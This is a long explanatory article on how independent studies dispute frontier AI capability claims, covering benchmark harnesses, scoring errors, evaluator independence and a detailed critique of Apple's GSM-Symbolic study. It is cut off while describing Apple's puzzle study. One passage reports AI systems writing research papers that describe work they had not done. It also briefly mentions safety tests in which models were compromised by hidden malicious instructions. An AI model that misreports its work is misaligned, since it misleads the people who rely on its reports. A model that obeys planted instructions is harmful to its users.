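# Independent studies that dispute frontier AI capability claims, and how they are received

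## What is claimed, who tests it and who disagrees

AI companies regularly announce what their newest systems can do, usually with test scores. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task, whether the developer states it or readers infer it from the scores. The claims that draw the most attention are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A small number of companies make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

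A study is independent if its authors did not build the tested model and do not answer to those who did. Since 2024, several such studies have reported that frontier models can do less than people had claimed. Researchers at Apple tested models on school mathematics and on puzzles. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing examined what reasoning training adds to models. Other teams graded models' olympiad proofs, timed programmers who worked with AI tools, and compared novices in a biology laboratory with and without AI help. Critics have disputed most of these studies, questioning both their methods and what their authors stood to gain. It is unclear which kind of criticism has more influence on whom people believe.

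### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* explains that developers do this by rewarding the model for lines of reasoning that reach the correct conclusion, which works well for mathematics and programming but carries over poorly to open-ended questions.

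A model's written chain of reasoning does not reliably show how the model got its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, grants that the chains make models more accurate but says that the text does not necessarily reflect what goes on inside the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains, so outsiders who test their models must rely mostly on the answers.

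The chain also uses tokens. Testers limit how much text a model may produce in one answer (the token budget), and a model that reaches the limit partway through its working stops there, even if it has not given an answer.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) split a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task used to measure it, and the metric. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school mathematics, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. A question in this style might ask how much money a bakery takes in if it sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $3 a loaf. The correct answer is $54. A model that answers 54 gets the point even if its steps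 were nonsense, while one that reasons well but makes a mistake in the last multiplication gets nothing. A model that writes "fifty-four" may also get nothing if the grading program looks only for digits.

A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and in July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries, the model's score on the public set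 of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next flagship both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the OpenAI-specific harness. ARC Prize treats both the 62.7% and 99.9% figures as legitimate because the standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with the features its provider built for it.

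OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that score then spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it printed the comparison itself. The difference between the scores came partly from a change of model and partly from a change of software, and readers of the headline could not tell how much each contributed.

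Developers and outside testers can disagree about a model's capabilities without anyone lying. A developer has a product to sell, and it chooses which benchmarks to report, which settings to use and which rival to compare against. It also knows its own model better than anyone, so it may well be right when it complains that outsiders failed to get the best performance from it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some developers say their expertise lets them evaluate their models more successfully, while researchers reply that developers have a conflict of interest when a test may expose risks in their own products, and recommend third-party evaluation.

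The same difficulty arose on 17 November 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and put it 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Fable also ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra did not, which if anything raised Fable's score and cost. The lead might hold on the same 113 tasks at matched settings, but somebody with no product in the comparison is better placed to find out.

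### Score, inference and scope

People who argue about a study are often arguing about different things. They may doubt that the testers measured the score correctly. They may accept the score but doubt that it shows the presence or absence of an ability. Or they may accept both but doubt that the result holds for other tasks and newer models. An objection to one of these claims doesn't refute the others, and arguments often become heated because people treat it as a refutation of the whole study.

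Disputes over scoring can involve large differences. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) took fixed sets of model answers and changed only what the grading program does when it cannot find an answer in the reply. Accuracy changed by up to 22 percentage points, but not at all for three models that reply with a clear answer letter. The rule therefore penalised or favoured particular models without anyone noticing.

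Answer keys contain mistakes too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models through 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and found wrong keys for 63 of them, a little over 1%. An error rate that size hardly matters for a model that scores 70%, but it matters a lot when the top models score within a point of each other.

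A real scoring error can also have almost no effect on the results. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used an AI model to audit 612 answer keys. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the keys, failed to rebut 125 of the model's objections. That is about a fifth of the keys checked, but the rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because most of the 612 were questions on which leading models disagreed or all models failed. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between two models. Anyone who finds a flaw in a study's scoring therefore still has to show how much it changes the result, and in which direction.

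Construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, is central to deciding what can be inferred from the results. GSM8K questions, for example, require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a model can fail on any of them. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more care when people treat the results as evidence of "logical reasoning". Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

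Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it did on one occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with a student who passes by cheating without knowing the material and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. According to the paper, researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to explain away successes, though failures can be just as misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a failure that may hide competence. Some models cannot reply in the format required by a false-belief test, which checks whether one can track what another person wrongly thinks, but the probabilities they assign to the possible continuations may still favour the right one. Comparisons with people can also be unequal, as when human participants get instructions and practice rounds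 and the model gets neither.

The distinction between competence and performance can be abused, because if a defender can attribute every failure to performance, no test could count against a model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) notes that researchers disagree over whether the distinction is useful for AI, and suggests treating the probabilities inside the model as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. That requires access to the probabilities, which outsiders often lack. It is more practical to ask anyone who blames the test to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the score recovers, as OpenAI did with its two settings. Likewise, a sceptic who says that a model passed by memory or by a shortcut should remove that advantage and check whether the score drops.

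Studies of AI go out of date fastest in their scope, meaning the range of people, tasks and systems their findings apply to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a trial may show that access to AI caused a difference without supporting any conclusion about other people, tasks, organisations or versions of the system. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Models also keep changing. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, which leaves little time to design, run and write up a study. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially those on smaller open models, may not apply to the newest products.

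The easiest objection to a study is that it tested an old model, since this eventually becomes true of every study. The objection shows that a finding might no longer hold, but a new test is needed to find out whether it does. High scores are also limited in scope. ARC Prize stressed that its games are closed-ended and simpler than the real world, and that it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

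### Kinds of independence

Organisational independence means that the testers do not work for the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, rules out internal audit departments for this reason, even those with some distance from the product teams. Financial independence means that the testers' income does not depend on the results. This is harder to achieve, because an outside auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to bar organisations from auditing developers they had sold services to.

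Competitive independence means that the testers gain nothing when the tested model looks bad. Apple's papers are non-academic studies, independent of the laboratories whose models they tested. Apple is still an awkward example because it has its own commercial interest in AI.

A university affiliation also does not guarantee independence from AI companies. Two of the researchers in Quanta Magazine's article, Pavel Izmailov and Tal Linzen, work at New York University, but Izmailov also works for Anthropic and Linzen for Google. Linzen's laboratory has nonetheless published results critical of AI reasoning, so readers cannot infer a researcher's position from a second employer.

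Specialist testing firms can also have ties to the companies whose models they test. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for safety, says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But it has also developed 12 safety tests jointly with the chipmaker Nvidia, which releases models of its own. Gray Swan's results show no sign of leniency towards its partner: an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% chance of compromise.

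Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish control of a test's design from control of its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, money and model access it runs on. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. An outside group that tests a commercial model through the developer's paid service is in a similar position, because it can choose every question but the developer can still change the model, the terms or the price.

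### Capability and risk

Capability sceptics think current AI systems are much weaker than claimed, while proponents think the claims are broadly right. Few sceptics say the systems achieve nothing. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University persistently criticises how people explain AI reasoning, but he told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times" when asked about an OpenAI model's solution to a famous open problem in mathematics.

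People also disagree about risk. Risk optimists expect advanced AI to go well or to stay manageable, and risk pessimists expect serious danger. Someone may be frightened because they believe the developers' claims. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, expects AI to gain capabilities that people are not considering in advance, and calls it "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan for even a well-behaved one. A capability proponent who works at a laboratory may share his estimate of the technology but expect it mainly to speed up science. Some sceptics think the danger is remote because the systems are weak, while others worry about weak systems in positions of trust.

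Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine leading AI systems 15 open scientific problems, Inc. Russia reported, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the people who wrote the problems. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the system described work that it had not done. That count is uncertain because the judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine systems tested and had the most clean papers. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time. If the count is roughly right, the same finding can reassure someone a little who fears that AI will soon run research without people, and alarm a journal editor who receives such papers.

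This also makes it hard to infer people's motives from their conclusions. Someone pessimistic about AI risk might welcome a study that finds models unreliable because it supports caution, or resent it because it could encourage complacency. A company that sells AI would usually prefer its models to look strong, though perhaps not when regulators are assessing how dangerous they are.

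## Apple's GSM-Symbolic study of school mathematics

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released the GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) benchmark in 2021. It contains 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all with worked solutions. The problems require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the strongest models were answering about 95% of the test problems correctly.

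The meaning of such a score is less clear because the test problems are public and never change, so copies can end up in the text that developers use for training. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer when it appears to work the problem out, so its score doesn't show how well it would do on new problems.

In October 2024, five researchers at Apple and an Apple intern from Washington State University published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They rewrote 100 problems from the GSM8K mathematics test with new names and numbers and checked whether 25 models could still solve them. Many did worse, and all did much worse when a problem also contained an irrelevant remark. The researchers hypothesized that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The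 paper spread widely online and appeared in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Turning one problem into fifty

In the conference version, Mirzadeh and colleagues show how they rewrote a problem about a boy's toys. He has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. His aunt Sophie buys him a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, so the tube must hold 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

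The researchers turned the problem into a template by replacing Sophie, the nephew and every number with variables. Each of the three toy counts could lie between 5 and 100, the number of balls between 85 and 200, and the total between 100 and 500, provided that the counts added up to the total. A program then drew values at random. One draw might give 40 blocks, 25 animals, 12 rings and a total of 197 toys, which leaves 120 balls in the tube. The steps are the same as before, so a model that works through them should still solve the problem, but remembering the original answer of 14 will not help.

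The researchers wrote a template for each of 100 randomly chosen test problems and generated 50 versions from each template. They sorted the resulting 5,000 new problems into 50 sets of 100, with one version of every original problem in each set. They read ten versions of each template themselves and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

Of the 25 models, 21 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. These were small, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each problem came with eight solved examples and a request to think step by step. All the models except the o1 pair ran with random sampling switched off, so any change in their answers had to come from a change in the question.

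### Lower scores on the new versions

The table gives the accuracy of six of the models, in per cent, as Mirzadeh and colleagues reported it.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
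| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct (Meta) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

A model's score depended on which of the 50 sets it got. Gemma2-9b scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was around 15 points. When the researchers changed only the names, the scores varied less and stayed near the original score. Changing the numbers made the scores vary more and lowered the average. The researchers were troubled that names mattered at all, since changing them would not affect a child who understood the toy problem, but they had no children's scores for comparison.

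On average, most models did worse on the new versions. For 21 of the 25, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the model's scores on the 50 new sets. Contamination would explain this, since a model that had seen the originals would have an advantage only on those. The researchers wrote that all models declined, but three scored higher on the new versions, and GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point.

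The researchers also made the problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that costs $31. If the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% on problems of the normal length to 68.1% with one extra clause and 41.8% with two. Training Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra clause slightly improved its accuracy on problems of that kind but reduced it on problems with two.

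But o1-preview, the best model in the study, scored 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% on the same three levels. If declining on longer problems is a sign of imitation, o1-preview didn't show it, so this part of the evidence doesn't seem to support a hypothesis about "current LLMs" in general.

### Five small kiwis

The most famous result came when the researchers added irrelevant remarks, called distractor clauses, to the problems. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The task is to find how many kiwis he has.

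Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88 kiwis, including the small ones, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

All 25 models lost accuracy on problems like this. The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 65%", comes from Phi-3-mini, which fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%. It lost 65.7 percentage points, or nearly four-fifths of its original accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview lost 15 points, the smallest drop among the strong models.

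In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. These are explicitly given as current prices, and the task is to work out what he should pay now. The problem also includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

To show the model the right steps, the researchers then replaced the eight solved examples with eight versions of the same problem, without the distractor. Accuracy hardly changed for the models they highlighted. They also tried eight examples from other problems, each with a distractor that the solution ignored. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. The researchers took this as a sign of a deeper fault that better prompts would not fix. Oddly, some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems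 improved a lot when they saw versions of the same problem.

### How much could be luck?

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving any problem of this kind and takes a test of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, or 4.3 points on either side, so the same model could easily score 92 on one set of problems and 98 on another by chance. For a model that solves half the problems, the margin is nearly 10 points.

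In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov applied this reasoning to Apple's figures. GPT-4o's scores on the 50 sets ran from about 91% to 98%. For a score of 95 out of 100, their method gives an interval of roughly 89% to 98%, so the spread that Apple's researchers found noteworthy is no larger than chance would predict. Most models varied a little less than that, probably because all 50 sets use the same 100 templates and the hard problems stay hard in every set.

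The growing spread on longer problems has the same explanation. The standard deviation depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, and that product is largest when p is one half. If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, its scores will vary more, regardless of how it works internally.

The two sides used different tests to judge the drop in the average score. Apple's researchers tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as a fixed number. For Gemma2-9b-it, the new scores averaged 79.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0. The standard error of that average is about 0.4 points, so the original score of 87.0 is almost 19 standard errors away, which by this test rules out chance.

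But the 87.0 comes from one test of 100 problems, so it also has a margin of error of more than 6 points. Ivanova and her co-authors accounted for the uncertainty in both scores and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. A difference counts as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), and Llama3-8b did significantly better.

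Testing models one at a time can miss a small decline that most of them share, so the critics also tested seven models from different families together. With the largest model from each family, the decline was just significant (p = 0.047). With the smallest, it was not significant (p = 0.078), except in a test that looked only for a decline. This is weak evidence for the decline Apple reported.

The critics also argued that larger numbers, which lead to more arithmetic errors, could explain any decline. In the toy problem, the new versions need at least 85 balls and at least 100 toys in all, while the original had 14 balls and 62 toys, so the template could not have produced the original problem. From a separate test of addition, the critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more natural ones. The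 difference of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points the model lost in Apple's study. For Llama3-8b-instruct, which hadn't declined, the same estimate gave a difference of only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template.

Apple's researchers had anticipated this to some extent. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by a little over 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Arithmetic errors probably explain some of this decline. They explain far less of the drop to 41.8% on problems with two extra clauses, where 97.1% of the equations were still correct.

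None of this applies to the problems with distractors. When the critics writing in ICLR Blogposts ran the same tests on those problems, they found a significant drop in performance for every model. They called these the paper's most interesting results for the debate about reasoning.

### What Apple's researchers answered

In a later revision of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues thanked the critics and conceded that, under the critics' assumptions, the drop from the original problems to the new ones isn't statistically significant. They acknowledged that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly, but did not accept that the critics' assumptions were right.

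The critics and Apple's researchers disagree about what reasoning would look like. The critics treat each answer as a weighted coin toss, whereas the researchers think that someone who understands a problem will solve it every time. Suppose a pupil can do primary-school mathematics but not secondary-school mathematics. Given ten problems of each kind, she will solve all the primary-school problems and none of the secondary-school ones. She will score 50%, but she does not have a 50% chance on each problem. On this view, a true reasoner that solves the original problem should also solve every version in which only the names differ. The researchers showed that Gemma2-9b does not do this, and since the numbers stay the same in these versions, larger numbers can't explain its failures.

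The reply's argument is better than the original paper's, but it supports a different claim. GSM-Symbolic claimed that scores fall when the problems change, and suggested contamination as the reason. The reply is about consistency, and a model can be inconsistent without its average score falling.

The standard is also very strict. People copy numbers wrongly and lose track of what they were adding, and nobody concludes that they were never reasoning. Apple's researchers acknowledge this in a footnote but say that people extremely rarely make mistakes on problems this easy, which may be true of an attentive adult with pencil and paper. But an inconsistent model could be imitating reasoning, or it could be reasoning and making many mistakes, and changing the names in a problem doesn't show which.

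### Twenty of the models, tested again

Ivanova and her co-authors had to work from published averages. For *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), another team ran 20 of Apple's 21 open-weight models and kept the results for every problem.

This allows a fairer comparison. The team used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that gives each problem its own level of difficulty and then asks whether new versions of a problem are harder than its original. They repeated the fit on up to 2,000 simulated datasets for each model to see how stable the answer was. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly, all for the worse. (With a quicker method that the team tried first, it would have been ten.)

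Twenty tests should produce about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. After a standard correction for this, only phi-2, a Microsoft model from before the Phi-3 series, still showed a significant decline, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

"Only one of 20" understates Apple's finding, because the correction is designed to avoid even one false positive and so misses many real effects. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. Many of the models are closely related and all took the same test, so these aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence. Still, the new versions do seem to have been somewhat harder for small models.

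The team counted the whole numbers in the problems and found that those in the new versions were larger. The two collections differ by up to 12 percentage points, far too much for chance. Apple's researchers had written that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly", but they had counted the digits in the answers rather than the numbers in the questions. Once the team allowed for the larger numbers, the decline was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

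They then tried new prompts, two of which asked the model to write a short Python program so that the computer would do the arithmetic. With the simpler of these, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the new ones, so the largest and clearest decline in the study disappeared. Phi-2 had evidently been choosing the right operations but making mistakes when it carried them out itself.

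The other models failed in other ways. Gemma-2b's score stopped declining when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Meta-Llama-3-8B often gave an empty answer when the solved examples were laid out in a new format, and its score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% or less, perhaps because it struggled to follow the format and solve the problem at the same time. Apple's researchers had proposed that all the models were repeating patterns from their training data. The team found a better explanation for every model except gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. It inferred these explanations from the models' answers, without looking inside the models, and calls them hypotheses.

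Their figures also point to a probable mistake in Apple's table. For five pairs of models, each a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions, Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same average on the new problems and the same standard deviation to two decimal places. Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it both have 25.6 ± 3.25, for example. Five such matches are unlikely to be chance. In all five pairs, the 2026 team's result for the instruction-trained version is closer to the shared average than its result for the basic version, so someone may have copied the instruction-trained version's results into the basic version's row.

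If so, two of the most striking changes in the original study never happened. Gemma-7b's apparent drop of 24.4 points was only 0.3 points in the new test, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6. Ivanova and her co-authors, who relied on the same table, found a significant difference for four models, including these two. The 2026 team attributed the mismatches to updated model files and small differences in formatting. Those may well have contributed, but the largest mismatches are all in the duplicated rows.

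The re-evaluation, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, covers no models above 27 billion parameters and none from OpenAI. It also leaves out the distractors, which had produced by far the largest drops in accuracy.

### Were the distractors irrelevant?

People usually mention details for a reason, so a reader told that five of the kiwis were smaller than average may well suppose that the small ones are not meant to count. On this view, a model that answers 185 has made a sensible guess about what the questioner wanted, but the test scores it as an error.

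Testers tried to check this with an informal rerun of the distractor test, posted online in 2026. Apple had released its templates and the ordinary new problems but not the problems with distractors, so the testers made their own. They took 1,000 of Apple's problems, ten from each template, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant remark to each, using Apple's published examples as a guide. They then threw out the malformed problems, which left 945.

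They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label each remark as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It labelled only 117 of them, or 12.4%, as truly irrelevant. One of these mentioned a discount on orders of 50 or more, in a problem about a smaller order. Another said that some of the boys in a problem were brothers of some of the girls. The other remarks included one saying that three of a basketball player's shots had later been reclassified as worth two points instead of three. That remark does change the total, so the complaint about ambiguity is plausible.

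The testers ran three models: Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper came out. On the full set of 945 problems, they saw about the same drop as Apple had. On the 117 problems that passed the audit, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o's result matters most because it is an older model and still did well in the rerun. If only the new Claude models had done well, Apple could have been right in 2024 and models could have improved since. If the rerun is sound, the fall from 94.9% to 63.1% was largely a result of how the questions were worded, and was never good evidence about GPT-4o's reasoning.

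Nobody outside Apple can say how many of its distractors were ambiguous. The testers infer that Apple's problems were like their own unfiltered ones because both caused a similar drop, but two collections can lower a score equally for different reasons. At least one of Apple's problems, Liam's shopping trip, is not ambiguous, and o1-preview still got it wrong.

The audit is also shaky. The testers had a second AI model label the same remarks, and it kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 had kept 12%. The two models agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the drop vanished whichever model did the audit, which supports the testers' result.

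A harder problem is that the filter may have removed the difficult questions along with the unfair ones. A good distractor looks as though it belongs in the calculation, so a model asked whether a reasonable person might use it could well say yes, misled in the same way as the models taking the test. The remaining distractors would then be ones that no one would fall for, and a high score on those questions wouldn't mean much. The filter might even have removed the kiwi problem, since the testers defend subtracting the small fruit as a reasonable inference, yet most adults who stopped to think would answer 190.

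The testers date their runs to March 2026, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.5 until April, so at least part of the audit must have come after those runs. If the testers already knew which problems the models had failed when they decided how to filter, the filter is less trustworthy than one chosen in advance, even though GPT-5.5 did the labelling.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving all 945 problems to a group of adults, keeping the ones that nearly everyone answers as intended, and testing the models on those. If the models still do well, the distractor test mostly tested how well they guess what the questioner meant. If they fail because of remarks that people easily ignore, Apple's researchers had found a real weakness.

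Apple showed models eight worked examples in which the solution ignores the extra remark. A model that had merely misjudged the questioner's intention should have learned from these to ignore such remarks, but Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did not. This is evidence against ambiguity as the whole explanation for small models, unless they are simply bad at learning from examples. Ivanova and her co-authors raised that possibility and suggested the simpler test of telling the models that some of the information may not matter.

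### Which claims survive

Much of what Apple's researchers observed still holds for small open-weight models of 2024. These models did somewhat worse on average when the numbers changed, and their answers to the same problem could depend on the names in it. They did far worse on problems with distractors, by margins too large for any statistical correction to remove, and the rerun did not include such problems. The researchers' explanation, that the models were pattern-matching, has less support. Larger numbers account for part of the decline on the new versions, and only two of the 20 models that the 2026 team tested look like plain cases of pattern-matching.

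The case against the frontier models of the time was always weaker. GPT-4o did not decline when the numbers changed, o1-mini improved slightly, and o1-preview's loss of 3.3 points is within the margin of error for a test of 100 problems. The case therefore depends on the distractors, where the drops were large and the reason for them is disputed. In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues address the statistics of the original comparison but not the charge that their distractors were ambiguous. Publishing those problems would be the quickest way to answer that charge.

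Among these tests, only the rerun provides evidence about the models of 2026, and it covers two Claude models. Both handled the audited distractors almost perfectly but made mistakes on the unaudited ones, as GPT-4o had. A newer model may therefore still give a wrong answer, such as 185 kiwis, when a problem is carelessly worded.

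## Apple's puzzle study and the reported collapse of reasoning models

GSM-Symbolic included only two reasoning models, so it provided little evidence about them. Four of the Apple researchers then worked with two new colleagues on a follow-up study that focused mainly on reasoning models.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that reasoning models solved small logic puzzles reliably but solved almost none once the puzzles passed a certain size. They called this an accuracy collapse. They also found that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size, although one would expect harder problems to need more. The paper came out in June 2025 and later appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Critics soon challenged the design, for example in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and the researchers revised the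 paper in November. All the reasoning models they tested date from early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Why puzzles?

The researchers first compared models with and without reasoning on two sets of mathematics problems. These were MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for school students. A reasoning model writes far more text per answer, so they gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens. For example, if the reasoning model uses 20,000 tokens per answer and the ordinary model uses 2,000, the ordinary model gets ten attempts for every one by the reasoning model. They scored the models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

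Reasoning models and ordinary models did about equally well on MATH-500. The reasoning models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025. This could mean that reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that contamination had raised the ordinary models' scores on the older problems. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier, yet the models did worse on them. That points towards contamination, but the researchers couldn't settle the matter because they couldn't adjust the problems' difficulty.

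With a puzzle, Apple's researchers could make the task harder by adding pieces without changing the rules. The prompt contained all the rules, so a model needed no outside knowledge. The researchers also expected less contamination than in well-known benchmarks. A program could check every move to show whether and where a solution went wrong.

### Four puzzles that grow at different rates

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the right peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

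Call the disks 1, 2 and 3, from smallest to largest. The three-disk puzzle then takes seven moves:

1. Disk 1 to the right peg.
2. Disk 2 to the middle peg.
3. Disk 1 to the middle peg, on top of disk 2.
4. Disk 3 to the right peg.
5. Disk 1 to the left peg.
6. Disk 2 to the right peg, on top of disk 3.
7. Disk 1 to the right peg, on top of disk 2.

With three disks, moves 1 to 3 clear the two smaller disks out of the way, move 4 shifts the largest, and moves 5 to 7 put the smaller ones back on top. The same method works for any number of disks, N. The player moves the top N − 1 aside, moves the largest, and puts the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12.

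Checker Jumping starts with a single row of N red checkers on the left, a gap, and N blue checkers on the right. The two colours have to swap places. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the gap or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. With one checker of each colour, red slides, blue jumps over it and red slides again. The shortest solution has (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, which is 35 for five checkers a side and 120 for ten.

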